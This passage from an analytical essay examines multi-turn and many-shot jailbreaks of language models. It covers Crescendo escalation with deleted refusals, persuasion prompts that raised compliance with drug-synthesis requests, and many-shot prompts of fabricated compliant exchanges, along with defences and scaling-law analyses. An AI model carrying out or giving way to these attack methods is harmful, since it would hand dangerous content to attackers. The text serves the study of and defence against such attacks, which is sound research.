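One model from 2023 and one rather mild task are a weak basis for generalising. The researchers also chose this dialogue because it already worked, so figures like 99.9% are not typical. Their automated attack never got the same model to complete two of fifteen other tasks, although their manual attacks succeeded on both.

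### Refusals that leave no trace

An attacker can remove a refusal from the conversation. ChatGPT and Gemini let users edit an earlier message, which removes the old wording and the model's answer from the context. Russinovich and colleagues did this in most of their manual attempts. When a service had no editing feature, they started a new conversation. Their program automates the process. When a judge model finds a refusal, the program deletes the question from the target's context, keeps it in the attacker's notes, and tries another wording, up to ten times in a run.

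A model's reply depends only on the conversation it is given, so a refusal that a Crescendo attacker has deleted cannot affect what the model writes next. Only the attacker has any record of it. This is one of the clearest differences from Moghaddam's recruits, because a man who has turned a recruiter down remembers it, and so does the recruiter.

The finished transcript is poor evidence of how easily the model complied, because it contains only the steps that worked. The biographies that Klausen and colleagues studied are similarly limited to people who went on to offend. A wording that succeeds one time in five looks the same in the transcript as one that always succeeds. Some of the smooth escalation in published examples may result from removing the failed attempts.

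Russinovich and colleagues tested how much deleting refusals from the conversation helps by allowing their program zero, five or ten deletions against GPT-4. Without deletions, a misinformation task still succeeded every time, but an extremist manifesto was difficult. Allowing twenty rounds of questions instead of ten made up for only part of the loss. If a refusal only used up a turn, the extra turns should have made up for all of it. The remaining gap suggests that a refusal left in the context makes further refusals more likely.

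A defence can use the same fact. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each new message, the conversation so far and the model's previous reply. Once the system has refused one message, it refuses every later message in that conversation, whatever the message says. On two small models from 2024, the scoring and the continued refusals together cut the success rates of two automated multi-turn attacks from between 73% and 100% to 4% or less. Refusals of harmless questions rose by about three percentage points on each model. But the software around the model records the refusal only for that conversation, so a user who starts another one begins with a clean record unless the service links the two.

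### Would asking again have worked as well?

Rewording a refused question also gives the attacker another chance, and this raises a doubt about the whole method. Perhaps the escalation adds little, and Crescendo succeeds because the attacker gets to ask so many times. If a direct request succeeds with probability $q$, then at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

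Each run of the automated attack sends the model up to ten questions, and a task counts as a success if any of ten runs succeeds, so the attack can ask up to a hundred questions per task. If a model refuses a direct request 99 times out of 100, sending that request a hundred times would succeed at least once in 63% of cases. Crescendo's success on 98% of tasks with GPT-4 should therefore be compared with the results of a hundred direct requests per task, rather than one.

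Some of the 2024 results support this objection. Russinovich and colleagues recorded the smallest number of turns their program needed for each of fifteen tasks on five models. It needed only one turn in 13 of the 75 combinations, so there was no escalation, and two turns in another 28. These are the quickest successes, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run goes, but they show that in many cases a long escalation wasn't needed.

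The comparison with PAIR, the automated rewording method, suggests instead that extra chances don't explain all of escalation's advantage. PAIR averaged 40% on GPT-4. If every task had been equally easy, it would have succeeded on more than 99% of tasks within ten attempts, but it succeeded on 76%, so rewording evidently failed on some tasks however often it was tried. On at least eleven of the 50 tasks, escalation worked and ten runs of rewording didn't. However, the experiment did not give the two methods the same number of messages, so some of the difference may still come from extra chances.

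Zhang and colleagues controlled the number of chances, but only among multi-turn attacks. They allowed each attack up to 50 exchanges with the model in one condition, and at most ten in the other, with no more than three retries per turn and no fresh starts. On OpenAI's GPT-5, the success rate of XTeaming, an attack that plans several different lines of approach, fell from 57% to 32%, and the rates of two other attacks fell by at least 20 percentage points. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, at 24% and 25%. Its success on this model therefore does not depend on having so many chances, which is some evidence against the objection. Settling the matter would require comparing it with repeated direct requests, using the same model, goals, judge and number of replies.

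The same experiments nevertheless show how much repetition can help. Zhang and colleagues ran whole dialogues up to fifteen times, using either Crescendo's question-writer, which relied on random variation between runs, or XTeaming's, which followed a different plan each time. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, but the two ended with similar rates, so random variation was eventually about as useful as a new plan.

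Even if the objection is right about attackers, the steps can still have a large effect on the model's replies. In the swear-word experiment, making the first request raised the second request's chance of success on a single try from 36.2% to 99.99%. An attacker who could easily retry would still have had little need for the first request, because sending the second alone in ten new conversations would have had about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

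The preparatory text in an escalating dialogue can matter a great deal even if its parts do not need to be sent as separate turns. In *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues combined human-written multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and report that the jailbreaks kept their effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar when they pasted whole dialogues into one message.

Ma and colleagues report that their defence first flagged a problem at the second turn or later in more than 70% of multi-turn attacks, so checking only the opening message would miss most of them. The finding doesn't settle whether the early steps matter, because an innocent opening would pass a filter whether or not it affected the model.

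### How newer models do

In 2024, automated Crescendo succeeded at least once on all 50 tasks with Gemini Pro. On a second set of 100 tasks, its average success rate on GPT-4 was 63%, compared with 39% for many-shot prompting. Most developers' safety tests at the time used single requests, so these models had probably had little training against multi-turn attacks.

Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo against 21 models in a study published in May 2026. Success ranged from 87% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, to 21% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 79% on GPT-4o to 25% on GPT-5. But the attack still succeeded on 63% of tasks against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is also a recent model. When the researchers combined Crescendo's way of writing questions with XTeaming's way of revising and retrying them, success rose on all but two of the models, both Claude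 models, and reached 39% on GPT-5. For the commercial models, these rates describe the whole service, including any filters around the model.

Reported success rates also depend heavily on the judge. The Chain of Attack method had an 81% success rate on GPT-5 by its own standard, but 21% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell only from 24% to 19%, so its results are among the more trustworthy in this literature.

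Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for both single requests and conversations. For the conversations, policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, aim and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Graders then count the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100% of single harmful requests and behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99% and 69% (±9 percentage points).

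The gap between Opus 5's results on single requests and on conversations about self-harm shows that conversations are harder for the model, but not that each step makes the next one easier. A conversation gives the model more chances to fail, though that alone doesn't account for the gap. If each of ten replies failed as often as the model's replies to single requests, about 93% of conversations would pass, well above the measured 69%. The two tests also use different standards. Anthropic's experts criticised the self-harm conversations for long-winded answers and speculation about diagnoses, which have little to do with a user gradually getting what he wants.

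In some child-safety conversations, Opus 5 first accepted an innocent-sounding reason for a question and gave more detail than the experts thought wise, but it refused once later messages made the user's bad intentions apparent. Escalation gives a model more evidence of the user's intentions, and a model that uses this evidence can become more likely to refuse as the dialogue continues.

Text can also strengthen the model's resistance from the start. The figures above come from Opus 5 without any operator instructions. On Anthropic's website, claude.ai, where written instructions precede every conversation, the rates for the same model weights rose from 86% to 99% for child safety and from 69% to 90% for self-harm. The instructions may not explain the whole increase, because the model always reasons before it answers on claude.ai but did so in only some of the other tests.

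In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had the advantages that made Crescendo effective in 2024. It could call the model up to 400 times, learned when a filter had blocked it, and could rewind to an earlier point and try something else. Its tasks were computer attacks in a sealed test environment, where a program could check whether each attack had succeeded. Anthropic reports a very low success rate, but it tested the model together with its filters, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform alone. An outside company's automated attacker made 150 attempts on each of a set of example tasks and completed none, while human testers at another company completed one after roughly 100 hours.

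How well a model resists single harmful requests does not always match how well it resists them over a conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, tended to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did. An early objection leaves a Crescendo attacker with less of the model's own text to build on, unless he can delete the objection and ask again.

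## Does agreeing once make a model more likely to agree again?

Russinovich and colleagues' comparison of escalation with the foot-in-the-door technique suggests that a model complies with the fourth request partly because it complied with the first three, and not only because those exchanges made the fourth look harmless. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for sixty years, and their main explanations involve a change in the person that persists after the first favour.

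### Small favours and large ones

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In the first, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing every household product. Among women the researchers had not contacted before, 22% agreed. Among those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed. Another group had agreed to answer the questions but was never asked them, and 33% of these women agreed to the visit. Each group had only 36 women, so chance could explain why this last group differed from the other two. The experiment leaves open whether agreeing to a small favour is enough to make people more likely to agree again, or whether they have to carry it out.

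In the second experiment, the large favour was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Without an earlier request, 17% of people agreed. Among people who had been asked two weeks earlier, by a different person, to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Almost half agreed when the earlier request was on another subject, signing a petition about keeping California beautiful.

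Most later experiments found a smaller effect. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, which pooled over 120 experimental groups, concluded that the effect is real but small, and that nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one. Average correlations in such reviews range from roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 58% of people agreeing instead of 42%.

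Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Moghaddam draws on for his fifth floor, also proceeded by small steps. In the version published in 1963, an experimenter ordered 40 men to give another man what they believed were electric shocks, one for every wrong answer. The switches rose from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15, and 26 of the men continued to the end. Every participant started at 15 volts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the small steps from that of the orders. Each shock may have made the next one easier, since a man who has just given 285 volts has little reason to object to 300. But new information seems to have mattered more than the size of the step to the 14 men who refused. None of them stopped before 300 volts, when the victim pounded on the wall, and nine stopped there or one switch later.

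### What each theory expects to last

Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, holds that people often infer their attitudes from what they have done, much as an observer would. A woman who has put up a small sign concludes that she is someone who supports good causes. This belief should last as long as she remembers the favour and nothing contradicts it, and it should make her more likely to agree to requests for other causes and from other people. Freedman and Fraser's petition result fits this prediction well.

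Leon Festinger's older theory of cognitive dissonance starts from the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs. Someone who dislikes a policy and then writes an essay in its favour can reduce the discomfort by liking the policy more. The changed attitude to that policy lasts, and going back to the old one would bring back the discomfort. If a boss ordered the essay, the order explains why the person wrote it, so their attitude doesn't have to change. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to accept that the theories explain slightly different cases, with self-perception applying when people's feelings are vague and dissonance when belief and action clearly clash.

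Self-perception theory and dissonance theory both predict an effect that lasts beyond the conversation. A model with fixed weights and no stored memory can't retain such an effect, so experiments on models can only test what happens while the earlier exchange is still in the context. Within that context, self-perception theory predicts that agreement on one subject will spread to others, while dissonance theory predicts that the effect will depend on whether the model had a choice. If the model is simply continuing a pattern, the effect should depend on the words in the context and how closely they resemble the new request.

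### A milder insult first

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used two requests that the model often refused: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to make a regulated local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. They ran every prompt 1,000 times and had a language model judge the replies. Across all 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini complied in 72% of those that used a persuasion principle and 33% of those that didn't.

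Meincke and colleagues tested a foot-in-the-door technique they call commitment. The user first asked for a milder insult, or how to make a harmless chemical, and the model complied. The user then made the main request, for a harsher insult or for how to make a drug. Compliance with the main request rose from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, commitment was still the most reliable of the seven persuasion principles they tested. They note that their effects are about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments.

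The increase may not come from the earlier agreement alone, because the control for commitment was the bare request, with no earlier exchange. The longer conversation also made the user seem to be joking or interested in ordinary chemistry, and it contained a full answer for the model to imitate. In the control for liking, the user praised humankind, mentioned that he had a chemistry question, and asked about the drug. The model complied in 99.9% of these conversations, although it had agreed to nothing beforehand. A harmless preamble was enough to produce nearly the whole increase seen with commitment. Compliance with the insult request was just as sensitive to wording, ranging from 2% to 90% across the seven control prompts.

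The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It tested six regulated substances from different categories, rather than one drug picked by hand, and chose ones that the models refused only some of the time. The researchers ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35% to 51% overall, and the commitment principle raised it from 47% to 83%.

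The commitment result holds on newer models, with a smaller but still very large effect. It has the same weakness, because the control was again the request alone. Neither study tests a small favour on an unrelated subject, as Freedman and Fraser did with their petition. If agreeing by itself makes a model more compliant, then a model that has just written a limerick on request should be more willing to explain how to make a drug. Crescendo's swear-word experiment gives little reason to expect this, since the explicit request still succeeded less than 1% of the time after the model had complied twice.

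Meincke and colleagues call the model's behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it closely mimics human behaviour. They trace it to training text in which people usually follow through on earlier commitments, and don't claim that the model feels bound by what it has done. Several jailbreaks take their name from the foot-in-the-door effect, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for such attacks.

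The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order of foot-in-the-door requests. The requester asks for something so large that people refuse, then retreats to a smaller request. In the original 1975 experiment, this raised agreement with the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. With a foot in the door, imitating people and continuing the pattern in the text lead to the same behaviour. After a refusal, however, a model that imitates people should become more likely to agree, while a model that continues the pattern should refuse again. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which strategies based on retreating were among the least effective ways to persuade a model over several turns. Russinovich and colleagues' attack also did worse when refusals stayed in the conversation. Both results favour pattern continuation, though retreating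 may still have some effect.

### Essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran a standard dissonance experiment on GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. They asked it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. Then they told it the next task was unrelated, asked it to set the essay aside and give its true perceptions, and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, the ratings shifted in the direction of the essay, by 2.2 standard deviations from the control after a positive essay and 1.8 after a negative one.

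These shifts are much larger than those in comparable human experiments, but the comparison overstates the difference. The measure divides the shift by the spread of the answers, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than a group of people do, so the same shift produces a higher score for the model.

A positive essay could raise the ratings simply because positive text tends to lead to more positive text. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 900 conversations, in which they varied choice, the element that matters most in dissonance theory. In half of the conversations, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful. People usually change their attitudes little or not at all when they have no choice. GPT-4o's ratings shifted in both cases, but more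 when it was told it could choose.

On the study's standardised scale, a positive essay raised the ratings by 1.24 when the model had a choice and by 0.95 when it did not. A negative essay lowered them by 1.09 and 0.81. About three quarters of the shift occurred even when the model was only following an order, which leaves about a quarter that could be due to dissonance. Lehr and colleagues accept that the larger part may come from the text in the context. They regard the rest as evidence of "some functional analog to the human sense of self", but stress that it is probably mimicry and does not show consciousness. They also had another model rate the essays, in case the first model had written better ones when it had a choice. Controlling for essay quality hardly changed the result.

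The words "freely choose" could explain the extra quarter without the model having a self, because they are also part of the context. In human writing, people who choose to argue for something usually believe it, so a model that has learned this would predict more favourable ratings after a free choice than after an order. The model may also have read about the experiment itself, since Festinger's paradigm appears in many textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language models, warns that even new test material can't rule out that a model has learned in the abstract what such an experiment is supposed to show.

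Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) make a more basic objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that any effect of a prompt on a language model comes from the text in its context, so no experiment could rule this explanation out. Seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers drastically, and this can be explained without assuming that the model has a self. The formula for $p(y \mid c, \theta)$ shows that they are right about the mechanism. Lehr and colleagues' question is still meaningful, because one can ask which features of the text matter and whether the same features matter to people. But an effect of the word "choose" shows only how the model responds to that word, and leaves open whether the model has anything like the discomfort that the theory is about.

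### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Agreeing to a request involves a judgement about what the user wants, which makes these experiments hard to interpret. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied repetition in a task that has a right answer and no social side at all. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total:

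$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t],$$

where $S_t$ is the total after turn $t$ and $D[k_t]$ is the number for that turn's word.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that kept getting 99% of turns right would have a better than 50% chance of completing 68 turns without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the first seven models tested, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each turn was evidently falling, either because the conversation was getting longer or because its earlier mistakes were in its context.

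To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition. If the history gave the previous total as 50 instead of the correct 40, and the model added 7 to get 57, the answer counted as right. This kept a planted error from lowering the score just by making later totals wrong. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one.

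Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, although the experimenters made the mistakes and put them where the model's answers would be. Neither self-perception nor dissonance is needed to explain why a model that reads a long list of wrong sums produces another. The researchers suggest that the effect is related to in-context learning, with the model picking up a pattern of wrong answers just as it would pick up a pattern of correct ones. The effect weakened when they removed the earlier turns from the context, as one would expect of conditioning.

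The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may make a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context, and these models no longer have access to their reasoning from earlier turns.

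This seems to conflict with the 2026 persuasion study, in which reasoning models were still much more likely to comply after a smaller request. The difference may lie in the task. When doing a sum, a model can ignore its earlier answers and look up the number again. When deciding whether to answer a doubtful question, it has reason to consider the earlier conversation, which is evidence about who is asking and why. If so, a model may agree again either because it is copying a pattern, which reasoning can stop, or because it is drawing conclusions from the conversation, which reasoning may even strengthen. These look alike from outside, but an experimenter could separate them by telling a reasoning model that the earlier exchange came from a different user. That should leave copying unaffected but remove the basis for inferring the current user's purpose.

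### The same words from someone else

The decisive comparison is whether a model's own past reply weighs more than the same words from someone else. Suppose the detective-novel chatbot has already given away one ending. Let $c_{\text{own}}$ be a context in which that answer appears as the chatbot's reply, and $c_{\text{other}}$ one in which the user quotes it, word for word, from a friend. The quantity to measure is

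$$\Delta = p(\text{agree} \mid c_{\text{own}}, \theta) - p(\text{agree} \mid c_{\text{other}}, \theta).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, having agreed has no effect beyond that of having read the answer. If $\Delta$ is positive, labeling the answer as the model's own reply has an additional effect, which is the closest thing to commitment that a model with fixed weights could show.

A forged answer in the chatbot's turn has the same effect as a genuine one, so only the label marking an answer as the chatbot's can matter here. Meincke and colleagues relied on this in 2025 for two of their principles, when they sampled the model's first reply once and reused it in all later conversations.

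The best evidence so far on the label's effect comes from the dispute about Putin. Cummins and colleagues found that a positive or negative essay changed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. The model therefore doesn't need to have written the essay to be affected by it, though its own essay could still have a larger effect. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say their new data invalidate this evidence, so the question remains open. For jailbreaks, Bullwinkel and colleagues' pasted dialogues suggest that $\Delta$ is small at most, since removing the labels hardly changed their probe's readings.

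One result suggests the opposite. In the 2026 persuasion study, some prompts contained information about an easier, related substance, and who supplied that information depended on the persuasion principle. The table compares these prompts, assuming that the prompts for all six substances follow Meincke and colleagues' published examples.

| What comes before the main request | Average compliance |
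|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| The model's own answer about an easier substance | 83% |
| A photo of instructions for the easier substance, from the user | 24% |
| Handwritten instructions for the easier substance, from the user | 31% |
| A remark that the model has discussed such procedures before | 19% |

The model complied far more often after it had written the instructions itself than after the user had supplied them. This would fit with the model being influenced more by its own words than by the user's. But the prompts weren't designed for this comparison and differ in other ways. The user offered the drug instructions as a gift the model hadn't asked for, which may have looked like manipulation. The model's own answer was part of a completed exchange in the same form as the new request, so the model only had to follow that example.

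The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with self-perception. The prompt included a remark that the model had done this kind of thing before. A person would infer an attitude from that information, yet the model complied less often than with no introduction at all. The prompt also asked the model to play a chemistry student, as did the controls for authority and unity, which averaged 25% and 23%. Compared with those controls, the remark made little difference. Telling a model that it has agreed before doesn't seem to have the same effect as an actual example of agreement in the context. To find out whether the example must also be the model's own, an experimenter would have to copy the model's answer about the easier substance into the user's message, leave everything else unchanged, and measure compliance again.

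## Is many-shot prompting an escalation at all?

Many-shot prompting doesn't lead the model through a series of steps. To get an ending out of the publisher's chatbot this way, a reader would write a few hundred exchanges in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels, then add her question about the lighthouse. The chatbot would receive all of this at once and write a single reply, having answered none of the earlier questions itself.

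*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the method soon after developers had extended the text a model can read at once from the length of an essay to that of several novels. The researchers used a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse to write example exchanges. They shuffled these examples, laid them out as a conversation, put the real request at the end and sent everything as one query. Because the order was random, later examples were on average no more extreme than earlier ones.

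Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. The share of harmful replies was still rising at prompt lengths of almost 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, roughly 128 examples were enough to work on all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

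A model can therefore go from refusing to complying without a rising sequence of requests and without having agreed to anything. On Moghaddam's staircase, each floor prepares people for the next. Anil and colleagues never compared a rising order with a shuffled one, though, so their experiment doesn't rule out that a rising order would help.

The subject of the examples mattered. When the final request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as the standard attack. Most of the categories tested showed the same pattern. A model given examples on one subject may learn only to answer requests on that subject. If the examples cover many subjects, it may be less likely to treat a new one as an exception.

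### A law for the number of examples

Besides counting successes, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply. This can reveal a change long before the reply is likely enough to turn up in a sample. Their measurements followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the harmful reply after $n$ examples, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many requests and sets of examples. The left side is large when the reply is unlikely and falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. $C$ sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how fast the examples change that, and $K$ is the value the left side approaches as the number of examples grows. If $K$ is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with slope $-\alpha$ and height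 $C$ at one example.

The table shows an invented case with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With $C = 10$ and four examples, the left side is $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$, and $e^{-5}$ is about 0.7%.

| Examples | Typical probability, $C = 10$ | Typical probability, $C = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% |
| 400 | 61% | 37% |

"Typical" means the geometric mean, because the law is based on an average of logarithms. The numbers also suit one-word answers better than long ones, because any single wording of a long reply is very unlikely, even if the model is certain to comply in some wording.

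Doubling $C$ moves the 37% point from 100 examples to 400, and safety training had roughly this effect in the experiments. Both ordinary training on good replies and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless ones made the harmful reply less likely at the start but left $\alpha$ unchanged. In the formula, this change is a larger $C$, which the paper's main text calls a higher intercept and one of its captions calls a lower one.

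The protection from a larger $C$ depends on $\alpha$. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but 1,024 if it is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that a larger $C$ could be enough to protect a model that can read only a limited amount of text. They also found that combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak reduces the number of examples an attacker needs.

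The same law described how models improved on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, as the number of examples grew. This suggests that many-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from examples. The attack is hard to fix because users depend on that ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, including harmful ones.

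### Attempts to flatten the line

Training aimed directly at the attack did no better in 2024. Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies after up to ten bad examples, then tested them with up to 30. Again, $C$ rose and $\alpha$ hardly changed. The researchers also tried adding text to a prompt with 205 examples. Putting model refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%, but they didn't check whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary work.

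A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did change the slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in a proper reply. The line became much flatter, and on some test sets it stopped falling. Even with as many bad examples as the context could hold, the attack almost never worked. The model also refused fewer harmless requests after the training.

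They also tested a simpler defence, in which the service removes the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, so an attacker has to make up substitutes. This stopped the attack on three of the four test sets without any extra training. In the 2024 experiments, changing these markers had not changed the slope and, if anything, had made the attack stronger.

The two studies may disagree about training because of the length of the attacks they trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery used attacks with between 8 and 65 bad examples, so their model was trained to ignore long patterns. But they tested one small model with at most 48 examples. They extrapolate that the attack might start to work again on one test set at about 256 examples, which would need a context roughly four times as long.

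### Working out who is speaking

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an account of in-context learning that also fits many-shot prompting. Most documents have a hidden property that makes them coherent, such as being a biography. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to work out from the earlier ones what kind of document it is reading. Their example is a list stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". The first two entries suggest a list of names and nationalities, so "Polish" becomes the most likely next word.

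They proved that this kind of inference produces in-context learning when the training text has a certain simple structure, and small models trained on artificial text with that structure did learn from examples. Natural language is much messier, so the proof doesn't directly apply to a chatbot.

In a jailbreak, the hidden property would be the kind of speaker whose replies the model is predicting. Let $O$ be an obliging speaker who answers everything and $R$ one who refuses harmful requests. If the examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent once the speaker is known, Bayes' rule gives

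$$\frac{P(O \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(R \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(R)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid O)}{P(x_i \mid R)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before any examples. Each example multiplies the odds by how much better it fits $O$ than $R$. A product is the same in any order, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the result. This is the main difference from the staircase model, in which the order of the steps matters.

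The account can also explain why the examples about discrimination failed. Those examples are equally consistent with a speaker who generally goes along with requests and with a bigot who would refuse to help with fraud. A varied set of examples rules out most such alternatives.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula they could fit to real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions as an assistant. According to the fit, this training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples. Training changed only the first fraction in the equation above. This is the same finding as a higher $C$ with an unchanged $\alpha$, obtained by a different method.

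The formula's fit is weak evidence that models work this way. On seven real models, most differences in fit between the Bayesian formula and three alternatives were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Training can also change more than the prior. In small models that they trained themselves, a method that contrasts preferred and rejected outputs also changed what the models had learned about each pattern.

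### Sudden shifts without a special step

Steady evidence can still produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially assigns the refusing speaker 10,000 times the probability of the obliging one, and each example doubles the odds in favour of the obliging speaker. The probability of the obliging speaker is then 0.3% after five examples, 9% after ten and 87% after sixteen. Someone who saw only the replies might think that an example around the thirteenth was especially important, even though it changed the odds by the same factor as the first.

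Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed this into a model that predicts where the shift will come. They use "belief" for the probability that a language model gives to one pattern of behaviour, such as answering like a psychopath, as against any other. After $N$ examples, the logarithm of the odds is

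$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\delta} + a m.$$

The constant $b$ is the starting point and is negative for behaviour that training has suppressed. $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for a little less than the one before. The last term describes steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations. Here $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ the model's sensitivity to it. The two kinds of behaviour are equally likely when $\log o = 0$, which happens at

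$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{b + a m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}.$$

For an unsteered model with the invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the probability of the suppressed behaviour is about 5% at nine examples, 50% at 36 and 98% at a hundred. If safety training lowered $b$ to $-12$, reaching 50% would take 144 examples. Doubling the magnitude of $b$ quadruples the number of examples needed, as in the invented power-law case.

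Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using sets of yes-or-no questions for five personas, including a narcissist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-back measurements and at 0.97 with the observed tipping points. These figures are less impressive than they look because the held-back measurements came from the same personas at other steering strengths, so the model was mostly filling gaps between data points. The researchers had also chosen personas they expected the language model to adopt within 128 examples.

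Even so, the result shows that a sudden change is not evidence of a staircase. In Moghaddam's theory, a recruit goes through something different on the third floor than on the second. In the belief model, every example has the same kind of effect, and rearranging the examples would change which one triggers the change.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the attack as implicit fine-tuning. It argues that reading harmful examples affects a model's internal activations much as training on them would, although the weights stay the same. Its approximation adds up one contribution per example, so it also ignores order. Which account is right makes little difference to the comparison with the staircase, because both describe accumulation.

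The order of the examples does have some effect on real models. Xie and colleagues found that it affected even their small artificial models. Chen and colleagues' defence places a single example of a refusal after the user's request, and they report that it greatly reduces the success of many-shot attacks, including on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If position didn't matter, one refusal should have little effect against a long list of compliant answers, and the refusals that Anil and colleagues put at the front did have little effect. The two defences differ in other ways, but a simple explanation is that models give more weight to what comes last in the prompt. That would depart from the product formula, but it would not be escalation, since a late example can count for more without being more extreme.

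Chen and colleagues suggest that the added refusal moves the model's representation of the request back to where it triggers a refusal. That can't be quite right for models that read from left to right, because later text cannot change their representation of earlier text. In these models, the added refusal must affect the reply instead.

### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

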